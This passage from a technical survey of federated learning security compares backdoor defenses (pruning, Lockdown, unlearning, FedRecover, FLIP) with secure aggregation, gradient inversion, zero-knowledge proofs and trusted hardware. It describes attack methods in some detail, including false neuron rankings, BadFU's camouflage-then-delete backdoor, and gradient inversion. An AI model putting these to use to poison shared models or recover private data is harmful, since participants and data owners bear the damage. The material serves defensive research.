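Malicious clients also take part in the fine-tuning, so they can strengthen the backdoor while honest clients restore accuracy. The effect was largest on CIFAR-10, where four of the ten clients were malicious and used the distributed backdoor attack.

Malicious clients can also send false rankings. Suppose ten clients rank 50 neurons, with rank 1 for the least active. Honest clients put a backdoor neuron at rank 10 and a neuron that the main task needs at rank 30. Malicious clients report 50 for the backdoor neuron and 1 for the useful one. With one malicious client, the averages are 14 and 27.1, so the server still prunes the backdoor neuron first. With three, the averages are 22 and 21.3, and the server prunes the useful neuron first. If accuracy then drops enough to stop the pruning, the backdoor neuron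 survives.

Wu and colleagues offer a second version that limits this influence. The server sets a pruning rate, and each client votes to keep or prune each neuron. In the example, if every honest client votes to prune the backdoor neuron and keep the useful one, the backdoor neuron is still pruned first even when the three malicious clients vote the opposite way, because it gets three votes to stay and the useful one gets seven. Honest clients with non-IID data will agree less, since a neuron that recognises the digit 3 appears inactive on the data of a client that has no 3s. On MNIST, voting brought the ASR below 10% in seven of the 18 cases.

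Wu and colleagues say that false rankings hardly affected the result when 10% of clients were malicious. This fits the example, but they give no figures. They make the same claim about attackers who deliberately place the backdoor in neurons that clean data use.

### Lockdown: separating clients' parameters during training

*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu et al., 2023) attributes the weakness of pruning in federated learning to "poison-coupling". Averaging mixes all the clients' changes into the same parameters, and honest clients then continue training from the result. Parameters that carry the backdoor can therefore become useful for the main task too, so pruning them also harms clean accuracy.

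Lockdown tries to prevent this coupling during training. Each client trains only a subset of the parameters, called its subspace, which starts out random. Over the rounds, each client drops parameters that contribute little on its own data and tries others. Malicious clients have an extra task, so they should end up with different subspaces from honest ones.

After training, the server keeps a parameter only if enough clients have it in their subspaces. If the quorum is five out of ten clients, the server removes a parameter that only two malicious clients use. Huang and colleagues report more consistent protection than earlier defenses gave, along with less communication and a smaller final model.

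The quorum could also remove parameters that only a few honest clients need to recognise a rare class. The server can ignore changes outside a client's declared subspace, but it can't check that the client chose the subspace honestly. An attacker who can predict which parameters honest clients will keep could put the backdoor in those parameters.

### Subtracting a known attacker's updates

If the server has identified the attacker and kept its updates, it can try federated unlearning, which removes one participant's influence from a trained model. Researchers developed much of this work for people who withdraw their data. *On Knowledge Editing in Federated Learning* (2023) summarises a method from *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation* (2022) that starts by subtracting everything client $a$ contributed:

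$$w' = w^T - \frac{\eta}{K} \sum_{t} \Delta_a^t$$

Here $w^T$ is the final model, and the sum covers the rounds in which the client took part. Subtraction alone damages the model because honest clients had reacted to the malicious updates. Suppose the attacker moved a parameter from 0 to 0.4 and honest clients then moved it back to 0.3. Subtracting 0.4 leaves it at −0.1, although it might have stayed at 0 without the attack.

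The server repairs this damage with knowledge distillation, a technique that trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes the old global model as the teacher and the model left after subtraction as the student. The method uses no client data, so the server needs inputs from another source, such as a public dataset.

The teacher still contains the backdoor, but if no input contains the trigger, the teacher behaves normally and the student has no examples of the backdoor to copy. A public photo collection is unlikely to contain the attacker's exact pixel patch, but it may well contain a semantic trigger such as a purple car.

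The server also has to store every client's updates, because it doesn't know in advance which clients it will need to remove. *FedQUIT* (2024) avoids the need for stored updates and public data by having the departing client do the unlearning on its own device. That suits an honest client that wants to withdraw, but removing a backdoor this way would require the attacker's cooperation.

Stored updates are a privacy risk too. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) considers a server that follows the protocol but logs clients' updates and compares the model before and after unlearning to reconstruct the deleted data.

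### FedRecover: replaying training without the attacker

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, use the stored updates to rebuild the whole training run. The server estimates what each honest client would have sent if the attacker had never taken part:

1. During the original training, the server saves every global model and every client's update.
2. After a detector flags the malicious clients, the server removes them and restarts from the original starting model.
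3. For the first 20 rounds, the remaining clients compute real updates.
4. In most later rounds, the server estimates their updates itself.
5. Every tenth round and in the last five rounds, the clients compute real updates again. The server also asks a client for a real update whenever its estimate contains an unusually large value.

In these experiments, an update is a gradient from one small batch of data. If $\bar g_i^t$ is the gradient that client $i$ sent originally, the estimate is

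$$\hat g_i^t = \bar g_i^t + \hat H_i^t\,(\hat w^t - \bar w^t)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the recovered and original global models. The matrix $\hat H_i^t$, which the server derives from the client's recent real updates, approximates how that client's gradient changes with the model. FLDetector makes a similar prediction with one matrix for all clients, but Cao and colleagues found that a shared matrix could leave the recovered model little better than random guessing.

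The MNIST experiments lasted 2,000 rounds. The schedule above requires real updates in 222 of them (20 + 5 + 197), which saves each client about 89% of the work of retraining. The measured saving was slightly lower, about 88%, because some estimates needed checking. With 40 of 100 clients malicious and trimmed-mean aggregation, recovery cut the ASR from 100% to 1% and gave a test error of 7%. Retraining from scratch gave the same ASR and test error.

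Reusing the old updates from honest clients without adjustment produced nearly random models. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data needed about 1,000 images to match FedRecover, and it did much worse when those images had a different mix of classes from the clients' data.

FedRecover shifts storage and computation to the server. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million clients, each joining 100 rounds, would need about 100 TB of storage for ResNet-20, a network with roughly 270,000 parameters. ResNet-18 has about 11 million, so the same system would need around 4,000 TB. Their experiments used at most 200 GB. They state that the computation for each estimate grows with the square of the number of parameters, but the algorithm they list avoids building the full matrix, and its computation grows only linearly.

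Malicious clients that the detector missed can attack again whenever the server requests real updates. In tests with an attack on overall accuracy, FedRecover matched retraining in most cases, but it fell behind under plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. Cao and colleagues also tested missed backdoor attackers who scaled up their updates to make up for the removed attackers. The ASR stayed low, but the server used trimmed mean, which handles scaled updates well, so a patient attacker with ordinary-sized updates would be a harder test.

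The method also assumes that honest clients are still available and still hold their data, which is more plausible for hospitals than for phones. The proof that the recovered model stays close to a retrained one requires a strongly convex loss, and the experiments used fairly small networks on simple tasks.

### BadFU: a deletion request that activates a backdoor

Unlearning can complete an attack. *BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious client that adds two kinds of triggered images to its training data. Backdoor images carry the attacker's target label, while camouflage images carry the same trigger with their correct labels. The camouflage images teach the model to ignore the trigger, so the backdoor has little effect during training. The client then asks the server to unlearn the camouflage images, which removes the only examples suppressing the backdoor.

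Lu and colleagues used five clients, one of them malicious. The attacker held most of the examples of the target class and poisoned less than 1.7% of all training data. The table gives the ASR before and after the deletion request. FedEraser approximates retraining by adjusting stored updates.

| Dataset and network | Before deletion | After full retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 24.1% | 97.0% | 90.4% |
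| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.9% | 92.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.6% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.3% | 91.0% | 49.2% |

Full retraining produced the strongest backdoor because it deleted the camouflage most completely. Robust aggregation during training didn't help. With the coordinate-wise median on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 6.6% before the malicious client's deletion request and 96.3% after it. A deletion request from an honest client did not activate the backdoor.

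The attack depends on the client choosing which of its images to delete. If the server instead removed everything the client had contributed, it would also remove the backdoor images. But an attacker with two clients could give the backdoor images to one and the camouflage to the other, then withdraw the second client completely. Lu and colleagues tested only a single malicious client, so how well this version would work is unknown.

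### FLIP: training honest clients against likely triggers

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, have honest clients work against the backdoor during training, without knowing who the attacker is or what the trigger looks like. Each client searches for small patches that fool the current global model and trains the model to ignore them:

1. For a pair of classes, such as cars and birds, the client looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that make the model classify its car images as birds. The altered image is $x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,p$, and the search minimises

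$$\ell\big(f_w(x'),\, y_{\text{bird}}\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The second term keeps the patch small.

2. The client stamps the patch on its car images, keeps the label "car", and trains on them together with its ordinary images.
3. It also searches in the opposite direction if it has more than five images of each class. To save time, it concentrates on the pairs of classes that seem to have the most room for improvement.
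4. Once the model is in use, the system rejects any input whose top label has a confidence below a threshold, 0.3 or 0.4 in the main experiments.

Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP with four malicious clients among the ten in each round, starting after the model had converged. The table shows the ASR with each part of the defense alone and with both.

| Dataset | No defense | Threshold only | Training only | Both |
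|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 51.8% | 22.4% | 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 98.5% | 30.7% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 83.1% | 52.5% | 22.9% |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of the triggered images still produced the attacker's label after the training step, so much of the final protection came from rejecting uncertain inputs. Rejection also discards some clean images. Together, the training step and rejection lowered clean accuracy from 77.8% to 71.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 73.0% on Fashion-MNIST.

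In Zhang and colleagues' results, Krum withstood this repeated attack on MNIST, although they write that all existing defenses failed against it. Krum's ASR was 0.1% and its clean accuracy was 97.6%, both better than FLIP's. Krum also had a lower ASR than FLIP on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy there was only 40.3%.

FLIP depends on how closely the reconstructed patches resemble the real trigger. In a single-shot test on CIFAR-10, training against random patches left the ASR above 80%, while training against reconstructed patches reduced it to 7.8% and training against the true trigger reduced it to 2.6%. The proof in *FLIP* also requires the reconstruction to be close enough to the true trigger, which a client cannot check, and it covers only a one-layer model with one honest and one malicious client.

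All the tests used fixed patches. The adaptive attackers ran the same search as honest clients and added the patches they found to their poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, their attack had an ASR of only 14.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 60.1%. A stronger test would use a trigger that the search is unlikely to find, such as sunglasses or a pattern spread over the whole image.

### How far honest training erases a backdoor

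An operator could also do nothing and wait for honest training to overwrite the backdoor. Unlike FLIP's clients, ordinary clients don't train against the trigger, so they erase the backdoor only when their updates happen to change the parameters it uses. How long this takes depends heavily on the aggregation rule, as the *BackFed* tests showed, and on whether the attacker built the backdoor to last, as with Neurotoxin and Chameleon.

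Waiting for honest training to remove a backdoor doesn't help if malicious updates keep arriving. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes "backdoor leakage", in which a defense's small errors add up until a continuously trained model has a backdoor. If one malicious update arrives per round and a filter catches 95% of them, about 50 still get through in 1,000 rounds. The backdoor grows if each of these updates adds more to it than honest training removes before the next one.

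The paper's defense, shadow learning, trains two models in parallel. The main model has no defense and learns the ordinary task well, while the second combines filtering with early stopping to keep the attack success rate low.

An ASR measured straight after a repair is hard to interpret if the model may be trained further. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wu and colleagues, the four of nine target classes with the lowest ASR after pruning had the highest after fine-tuning and weight adjustment. Their ASR rose from 12% or less to 46–50%, perhaps because the malicious clients rebuilt the backdoors in the remaining neurons. The ASR for the other five classes fell from 60–88% to 6–40%.

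A more informative test would measure the ASR over many rounds of training after the repair, with and without malicious clients. For a split-trigger backdoor, it would also measure the ASR for each piece of the trigger separately. Researchers can run these tests because they planted the backdoor, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't.

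## Secure aggregation and the inspection of client updates

Most of the defenses discussed so far need the server to see each client's update, and FedRecover needs it to store every update for the whole training run. But Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, warn that a dishonest operator could log individual updates and learn a lot about the people who sent them. Secure aggregation removes this risk by showing the server only the sum of the updates. It also hides the individual updates that filters need to inspect, so a malicious client can make its update a hundred times larger and the server can't tell which client did it.

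### Recovering training data from an update

Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from the gradient that a client computed on them. In the simplest case it takes one division. Suppose the first layer of a network computes $z = Wx + b$ from a single image $x$. The gradients of the loss $\ell$ are then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{jk}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\, x_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}$$

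Dividing the first gradient by the second gives $x_k$, the value of pixel $k$. If the gradients are 0.1 and 0.2, the pixel is 0.5.

Many networks start with a different kind of layer, and clients usually train on several examples at once, which blends their gradients. The attacker then has to search for the data, as *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (2021) describes:

1. The server makes up a dummy image $x'$ and label $y'$.
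2. It feeds them into the client's model and calculates the gradient they produce.
3. It compares this gradient with the gradient $g$ that the client sent.
4. It adjusts the dummy data to bring the two closer, and repeats.

The search minimises

$$\big\lVert \nabla_w\, \ell\big(f_w(x'),\, y'\big) - g \big\rVert^2$$

In a demonstration with batches of three face photographs, the attack succeeded within 50 iterations, out of a maximum of 300. Later attacks handle larger batches, combine information from several rounds, or recover text from language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

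Realistic training makes the search much harder. Under federated averaging, a client sends the result of many gradient steps, and the server never receives the intermediate models. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, found that the attacks have inherent limitations against realistic local training and concluded that they pose a limited threat to practical systems. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested modern image classifiers and three object detectors. All three detectors resisted reconstruction in normal training mode, and only one became vulnerable when clients trained it in the mode meant for making predictions. According to the study, reconstruction is improbable in modern, performance-optimised systems, even from a single image.

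Those conclusions apply to images and to a server that follows the protocol. A malicious server can alter the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that clients can detect this by running statistical checks on the model's parameters before they train. Its detector targets known attacks, so an attacker who knew the checks might find alterations that pass them.

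An update can also reveal private information without revealing a whole image. The anomaly detector DeepSight uses a client's output layer to estimate which labels the client trained on. In a hospital consortium, those labels could be diagnoses, so the defense extracts information that the hospitals may want to hide. An operator can keep old updates and attack them with better methods years later. The evidence suggests that exact reconstruction is unlikely in many deployments, but it doesn't show that individual updates are safe to share.

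### How masks hide each update

Bonawitz and colleagues introduced the first secure aggregation protocol for federated learning in 2017. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 2, 3 and 10. A and B share the mask 3, A and C share 1, and B and C share 2.

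| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +3, +1 | 6 |
| B | 3 | −3, +2 | 2 |
| C | 10 | −1, −2 | 7 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A real update contains one number per parameter, so each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed and expands it into a mask of the same length. The arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed number, and the masks are random over the whole range, so a masked value alone reveals nothing about the update.

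The masks hide attacks just as well. If C sends 1,007 instead of 7, the server gets a sum of 1,015 and can't tell which client caused it. With real updates, the server may not even be able to detect the attack.

### When a client drops out

Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If C disconnects after A and B have sent 6 and 2, the server gets 8 instead of 5, because the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel.

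Clients prepare for dropouts with secret sharing. Before sending its update, each client splits the secret behind its masks into pieces and gives them to other clients. A large enough group of clients can combine their pieces to recover the secret, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. When C drops out, the others send the server their pieces of C's secret, and the server uses them to work out the leftover 3 and subtract it.

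But C may only have been slow. If its 7 arrives after the server has recovered C's pairwise masks, the server can add 3 and learn that the update was 10. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and shares pieces of it with the other clients too. If C's private mask is 4, it sends 11. The other clients reveal C's private mask if its message arrived in time, and its pairwise masks if it didn't, but never both. If the 11 arrives late, the server can add 3 to get 14, but it can't subtract the private mask to recover the update.

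These steps take several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova (2026) report in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that requiring phones to stay online through several rounds has limited its use.

The protocol also can't hide what the sum reveals. Eichner and colleagues describe a server that simulates every client but one and has the fake clients send zero, so the sum equals the one real update. A malicious server could also get around the protocol by sending clients different models. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) suggests having each client send a short fingerprint of the model it received and excluding clients whose fingerprint differs from the majority's.

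### Which defenses need only the sum

Secure aggregation rules out Krum, the median, trimmed mean, FLTrust and the clustering detectors in their ordinary form. Defenses that act before or after aggregation can still work.

Under secure aggregation, honest clients can still harden the model during local training, as in FLIP. Validators can vote on the new global model, as in BaFFLe, but not on each client's model, as CrowdGuard requires. The server can add noise to the sum, or prune and fine-tune the finished model. It can also train a separate model for each group of clients and combine the models' predictions by vote, because the voting certificates do not depend on what the server sees within a group.

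The robust learning rate reverses the step for a parameter when clients disagree on its direction. To decide when to do this, the server needs only the number of clients whose updates would increase or decrease each parameter. Clients could submit the sign of each change, as 1 or -1, through secure aggregation alongside their updates. But a malicious client could submit 50 instead of 1, or signs that don't match its update, so the server would need further checks.

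If each client clips its own update and the server adds noise to the sum, a malicious client can skip the clipping. This does not weaken the privacy of the honest clients, whose contributions are still limited, but it invalidates the robustness certificate based on client-level privacy, because that certificate requires a limit on the malicious updates.

A defense can also check inputs once the model is in use. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026) look for neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs but respond strongly to a trigger. The server records normal activations on a small clean dataset, sets a threshold for each class, and rejects predictions whose activations exceed it. They report catching 100% of poisoned images in a model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%. This detection rate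 is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, since rejecting every image would also catch 100%. The method also depends on the backdoor using otherwise inactive neurons, and the pruning experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that many backdoors share neurons with the main task.

### Proving that a hidden update is short

A client can prove that its update satisfies a rule without revealing the update. It first sends a commitment, a value that fixes the update but hides it. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update satisfies the rule and reveals nothing else. The server excludes any client whose proof fails.

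Norm bounds suit this approach because they reduce to sums and products. Armadillo uses the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. To prove that an update $x$ of whole numbers is no longer than $B$, the client finds whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_4$ such that

$$B^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

If $B = 10$, the update (3, 5) has a squared length of 34. The difference $B^2 - 34 = 66$ equals $8^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2$, so the client can complete the proof. The update (9, 5) has a squared length of 106, which makes the difference −6. The client cannot complete the proof for this update because a sum of squares cannot be negative.

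This proof has a loophole because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped at 101, −6 would be the same as 95, which is $9^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2$. The client must therefore also prove that all its numbers are too small to wrap around. Armadillo's arithmetic wraps at a 253-bit number, far above the values an honest client needs.

The table compares five systems, using the description by Ma and colleagues.

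| System | Rounds with 1,000 clients | What it can check | If a client cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | Any rule about one update | Unclear |
| RoFL | 6 | Total length and largest entry | The server aborts |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | Total length and largest entry | The server aborts |
| ACORN-robust | 9–13 | Total length and largest entry | The server finds and removes the client |
| Armadillo | 3 | Total length and largest entry | The server removes the client |

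In EIFFeL, each client splits its update among all the others, who check it together. This allows more complicated rules, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. Ma and colleagues contradict themselves on whether EIFFeL always produces a sum when clients cheat. RoFL adds proofs to the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, and ACORN makes the proofs smaller. If a system aborts when it receives an invalid proof, a malicious client can stop training just by sending one in every round.

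Armadillo replaces pairwise masks with encryption whose keys add up along with the messages. Client $i$ encrypts its update $x_i$ as

$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + \Delta\, x_i$$

Here $A$ is a public matrix, $s_i$ a secret key of 256 numbers, $e_i$ a random error, and $\Delta$ a constant large enough for the server to round the errors away. Adding the encrypted updates gives an encryption of their sum under the sum of the keys. The server therefore needs only the total of the keys:

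1. Each client sends its encrypted update, with proofs that the update is within the bounds and that the encryption is correct. It also splits its key among a committee of 512 clients.
2. The server drops clients with invalid proofs and passes the pieces on. A committee member that receives a bad piece can send a complaint that the server can verify.
3. The server drops the clients responsible. Each committee member adds up its pieces from the remaining clients and returns only the total, from which the server recovers the sum of the keys.

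A client that disappears before sending its update leaves no masks behind. Using few rounds also saves a lot of time, because the server has to wait for slow phones in each round. Ma and colleagues simulated aggregation with 1,000 clients, assuming that up to 10% of them could drop out in total. Armadillo took 37–55 seconds per aggregation, and ACORN-robust took at least 203–341 seconds. ACORN-robust's designers never implemented it, so its figures combine simulated waiting times with estimated computation times.

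Armadillo's privacy guarantee holds only if the server follows the protocol, though the server may collude with a limited share of clients. Ma and colleagues note that RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy even against a malicious server but give no formal proof.

Model size is the main obstacle. For about 16,000 parameters, each client needed 15 seconds on one core of a recent laptop processor and sent 660 KB. ResNet-18 is about 700 times larger. If computation time and upload size kept growing in proportion, one ResNet-18 update would take almost three hours and 350 MB. The tested settings also round every parameter change to a whole number between −6 and 6, so that the sum of up to 5,000 updates doesn't wrap around. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models on phones and similar devices, and consider large language models out of scope.

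### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid norm proof shows that an update is short, but the client may still have trained dishonestly. The proof requirement stops model replacement with a very long update, but an attacker who uses projected training can keep a backdoored update within the bound and produce a valid proof for it. Ma and colleagues describe norm bounds as a practical first line of defense that more sophisticated attacks can evade.

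The server also has to announce the bound before clients send anything, so the attacker knows the limit. FLAME sets its bound to the median length of the updates it receives, which the server can't calculate when it sees only a sum. Instead, each client can submit a 1 if its update is shorter than the current bound and a 0 otherwise. Secure aggregation then gives the server the share of updates below the bound, which it can use to adjust the bound for the next round. Malicious clients can lie, but each gets only one vote if it must prove that its answer is 0 or 1.

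Proofs can also cover an update's direction. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which clients prove limits on both the length and the cosine similarity of a hidden update. Such a check could bring part of FLTrust to secure aggregation if the server published its own update as the reference. It would also have FLTrust's weakness. In the earlier five-client example, the malicious update was closer to the server's direction than the update from an honest client with rare data.

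A client can prove that its update satisfies a rule if the rule involves only that update and public values. It can't prove by itself that its update belongs to the largest cluster or has the lowest Krum score, because both depend on other clients' updates, which it can't see. Even a proof that it ran the official training code wouldn't show that its images had the right labels.

### Filtering encrypted updates

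Secure multiparty computation lets several parties run the filter together, comparing clients' updates without any party seeing them. With two servers, each client splits its update into two random-looking pieces that add up to it, and sends one piece to each server.

| Client | Update | Piece for server 1 | Piece for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 6 |
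| Sum | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Each server adds its own pieces, and the two totals together give 15. Multiplying and comparing hidden values is harder because the servers have to exchange messages. With homomorphic encryption, a single server can calculate directly on encrypted values, but addition is again much easier than comparison.

Robust filters need many multiplications and comparisons. For a model with a million parameters, computing Krum's pairwise distances alone takes about 190 million multiplications with 20 hospitals and 500 billion with 1,000 phones. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain that sorting and clustering add further computation because a program running on hidden data must always do the maximum amount of work. An ordinary program can stop as soon as it has the answer, but stopping early here would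 reveal something about the data.

Researchers have built such filters despite the overhead. FLAME has a private version in which two servers run its filter on hidden models. Lesaignoux and colleagues list several others: BREA and ByzSecAgg use multiparty computation for filters similar to Multi-Krum, PRFL uses it for FLTrust, and ShieldFL compares directions under homomorphic encryption.

ELSA also splits updates between two servers, but uses them to validate each client's input. This spares clients much of the proving they would have to do in a single-server system. ELSA still checks updates individually and has the same limits as a norm proof.

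None of the two-server systems protects privacy if the servers share their pieces. Ma and colleagues doubt that a company running both servers can make the separation convincing, and hiring an outside operator adds cost and risk. A hospital consortium may find separation easier, since two members that don't fully trust each other could each run a server.

Encryption doesn't improve the filter's decisions. At best, a private version of FLAME removes the same clients as the ordinary version, including the honest ones with unusual data. Designers also have to decide who learns which clients the filter removed. The operator needs this information to ban attackers, but it also reveals that some honest clients have unusual data.

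### Audits that hide updates only from outsiders

Some protocols with similar cryptography protect against a different threat. In the system that Lesaignoux and colleagues propose, the aggregator sees every update in full, and the proofs prevent it from cheating when it combines them:

1. Each client publishes a commitment to its update and sends the update itself to the aggregator.
2. The aggregator compares the direction of each update with that of the sum of all updates.
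3. It excludes updates whose similarity falls below a threshold and averages the rest with weights.
4. It publishes the result with proofs that it performed each step correctly on the committed updates.

Anyone can check the proofs without learning the updates, which clients were excluded, or how many were. The researchers chose cosine similarity and a threshold because medians and Krum would take too much computation to prove. Against the poisoning attacks they tested, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and the proofs took minutes to produce and check.

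The system would suit a consortium whose members are willing to show their updates to one aggregator but don't trust it to combine them properly. It offers no protection against gradient inversion by that aggregator. A large coordinated group of malicious clients can also pull the reference direction towards the backdoor, because the reference direction includes their updates.

Lesaignoux and colleagues add that hiding the exclusions gives adaptive attackers less feedback. The benefit is limited, because an attacker using 3DFed can still look for its own indicator in the next global model.

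### Inspecting the sums of small groups

The server can also run ordinary secure aggregation separately in small groups of clients. It assigns clients to groups at random, gets one sum per group, and treats each group's average as an individual update. It can then take the median of these averages or discard an unusual one. This needs little new cryptography, and the calculation resembles bucketing.

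Larger groups hide each client better but make attackers harder to find. The table assumes 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The last column is for a malicious update three standard deviations from the honest mean. Averaging over a group of $s$ clients divides this shift by $s$ but, if honest updates vary independently, divides the standard deviation between honest groups by only $\sqrt{s}$.

| Group size | Groups | Groups with an attacker, on average | Shift of a group with one attacker, in standard deviations |
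|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

With groups of ten, most groups contain an attacker, so the median no longer has an honest majority. Each affected group also looks almost normal. With groups of two, fewer than 20% of groups contain an attacker, but the server sees the sum of only two clients' updates, and it still can't identify which member of a suspicious group to ban.

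Regrouping the clients could identify the attacker, but it could also reveal the other clients' individual updates. If the updates from clients A and B sum to 5, those from B and C to 13, and those from A and C to 12, the server can work out that the individual updates are 2, 3 and 10. Updates normally change between rounds, so the calculation would be less exact in practice. But Ma and colleagues cite work by So and colleagues showing that a server can infer client data from sums over many rounds if the sets of clients aren't chosen carefully. The server should therefore never ask for overlapping sums of the same updates, and fixed groups are safer for privacy than reshuffled ones, although they put the same honest clients with the same attacker every time.

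### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides a program's memory from the computer's owner. Through remote attestation, the hardware can also prove to someone else exactly which program is running. An operator can then process individual updates without being able to look at them. The system that Eichner and colleagues designed at Google works as follows:

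1. A program called the ledger runs in protected hardware and creates encryption keys.
2. A client downloads its task, the ledger's attestation, and a policy that lists every program allowed to process its upload and how many times.
3. The client checks the attestation and the policy, then encrypts its update and uploads it.
4. When a program on the server asks for the data, the ledger checks the program's own attestation against the policy. It releases the decryption key only if they match.
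5. The approved programs, also in protected hardware, clip and add the updates, add noise, and release only the final result.

Clients can also require that the policy and the ledger's software appear in a public log, so outsiders can inspect every program that might process the data. The limit on repeated use stops the operator from running the same analysis many times and averaging out the noise. A client's privacy guarantee holds even if every other client is fake, because the client has checked that the program will clip its update and add enough noise.

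Programs in protected hardware work on unencrypted numbers, so they could run almost any filter. SEAR uses such hardware for robust aggregation. Most of the added time goes to copying data into protected memory and decrypting it, and Eichner and colleagues found that computation adds much less overhead than moving data. They also note that few graphics processors supported such protection when they wrote, which limits heavy machine-learning work.

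Filtering updates in hardware can still conflict with differential privacy. Google's design allows unverified code to process client data before the private aggregation step, but only one client's at a time. A filter such as FLAME compares clients' updates with each other, so one client's update can change whether the server counts many others. Noise that hides one clipped update may not hide that larger change, so the operator would need a new privacy analysis for the whole filter.

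Clients must trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the operator. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model. A side channel is indirect evidence, such as timing or memory access patterns, that a computer's owner may be able to observe even when the contents are encrypted.

Attestation on the server doesn't show what happened on the client. Suitable protected hardware isn't widely available on phones, so a malicious client can still send any update it likes. Eichner and colleagues describe an alternative in which clients upload encrypted data and protected hardware on the server trains the model. They propose it as a way to train larger models, but it would also stop attackers from scaling or otherwise crafting their updates. Attackers could then only poison their data, which required far more compromised clients in the experiments by Bagdasaryan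 and colleagues. The drawback is that personal data leave the phone, though encrypted.

### What companies have deployed

Each round of federated training for Google's keyboard, Gboard, involves hundreds to thousands of devices, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports that the Spanish model announced in 2022 had a differential privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 8.9$. For models trained with secure aggregation, such as the US English one, Google can't inspect individual updates, so it has to rely on defenses that need only their sum.

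Eichner and colleagues describe systems from two other companies. Meta's Papaya uses protected hardware for secure aggregation, while Apple encrypts updates with temporary keys and aggregates them in memory with differential privacy. Neither lets outsiders verify what the server does. In 2024, Daly and colleagues named verifying server-side privacy as one of the main unsolved problems.

Google's newer systems address that problem, but the announced uses are in analytics, which counts or measures things across many devices without training a shared model:

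- Gboard finds new words with protected hardware. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.
- The same technique supports an analysis of how people use generative AI tools, described in Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. A language model inside the hardware labels conversations by topic, and the system releases only noisy totals.
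- Android's SafetyCore service is adopting a system that combines protected hardware with a new form of secure aggregation to measure how well its safety classifiers work. Each phone sends its data in a single message, and small committees of phones help to decrypt the total. Gascón and Raykova explain that individual data stay encrypted even inside the hardware, so a flaw in the hardware alone wouldn't expose them.

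Malicious clients are a smaller problem in analytics than in model training. If the system limits each phone to a few words, a fake phone can add only a few false counts, and the noise and thresholds make a rare word unlikely to appear in the result. In model training, however, an update within its length limit can still contain part of a backdoor. Success in analytics is therefore weak evidence that the same systems would protect a trained model. In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage expected to apply the technique to Gboard's model training soon. The system that Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026 is still for analytics.

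## Peer-to-peer training and split learning

In all the systems described so far, a server combines the clients' updates, even when encryption or protected hardware limits its access to them. Peer-to-peer training has no server, so each client must defend itself using only the models its neighbours send. Split learning keeps the server, but clients often train one after another, so the server has no set of simultaneous updates to compare.

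### How a minority can surround one client

In peer-to-peer training, the clients form a communication graph, and each exchanges models only with its neighbours. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, describe a typical round:

1. Client $i$ trains its own model $w_i$ on its own data.
2. It sends the result to its neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$ and receives theirs.
3. It mixes its own model with a combination of the models it received:

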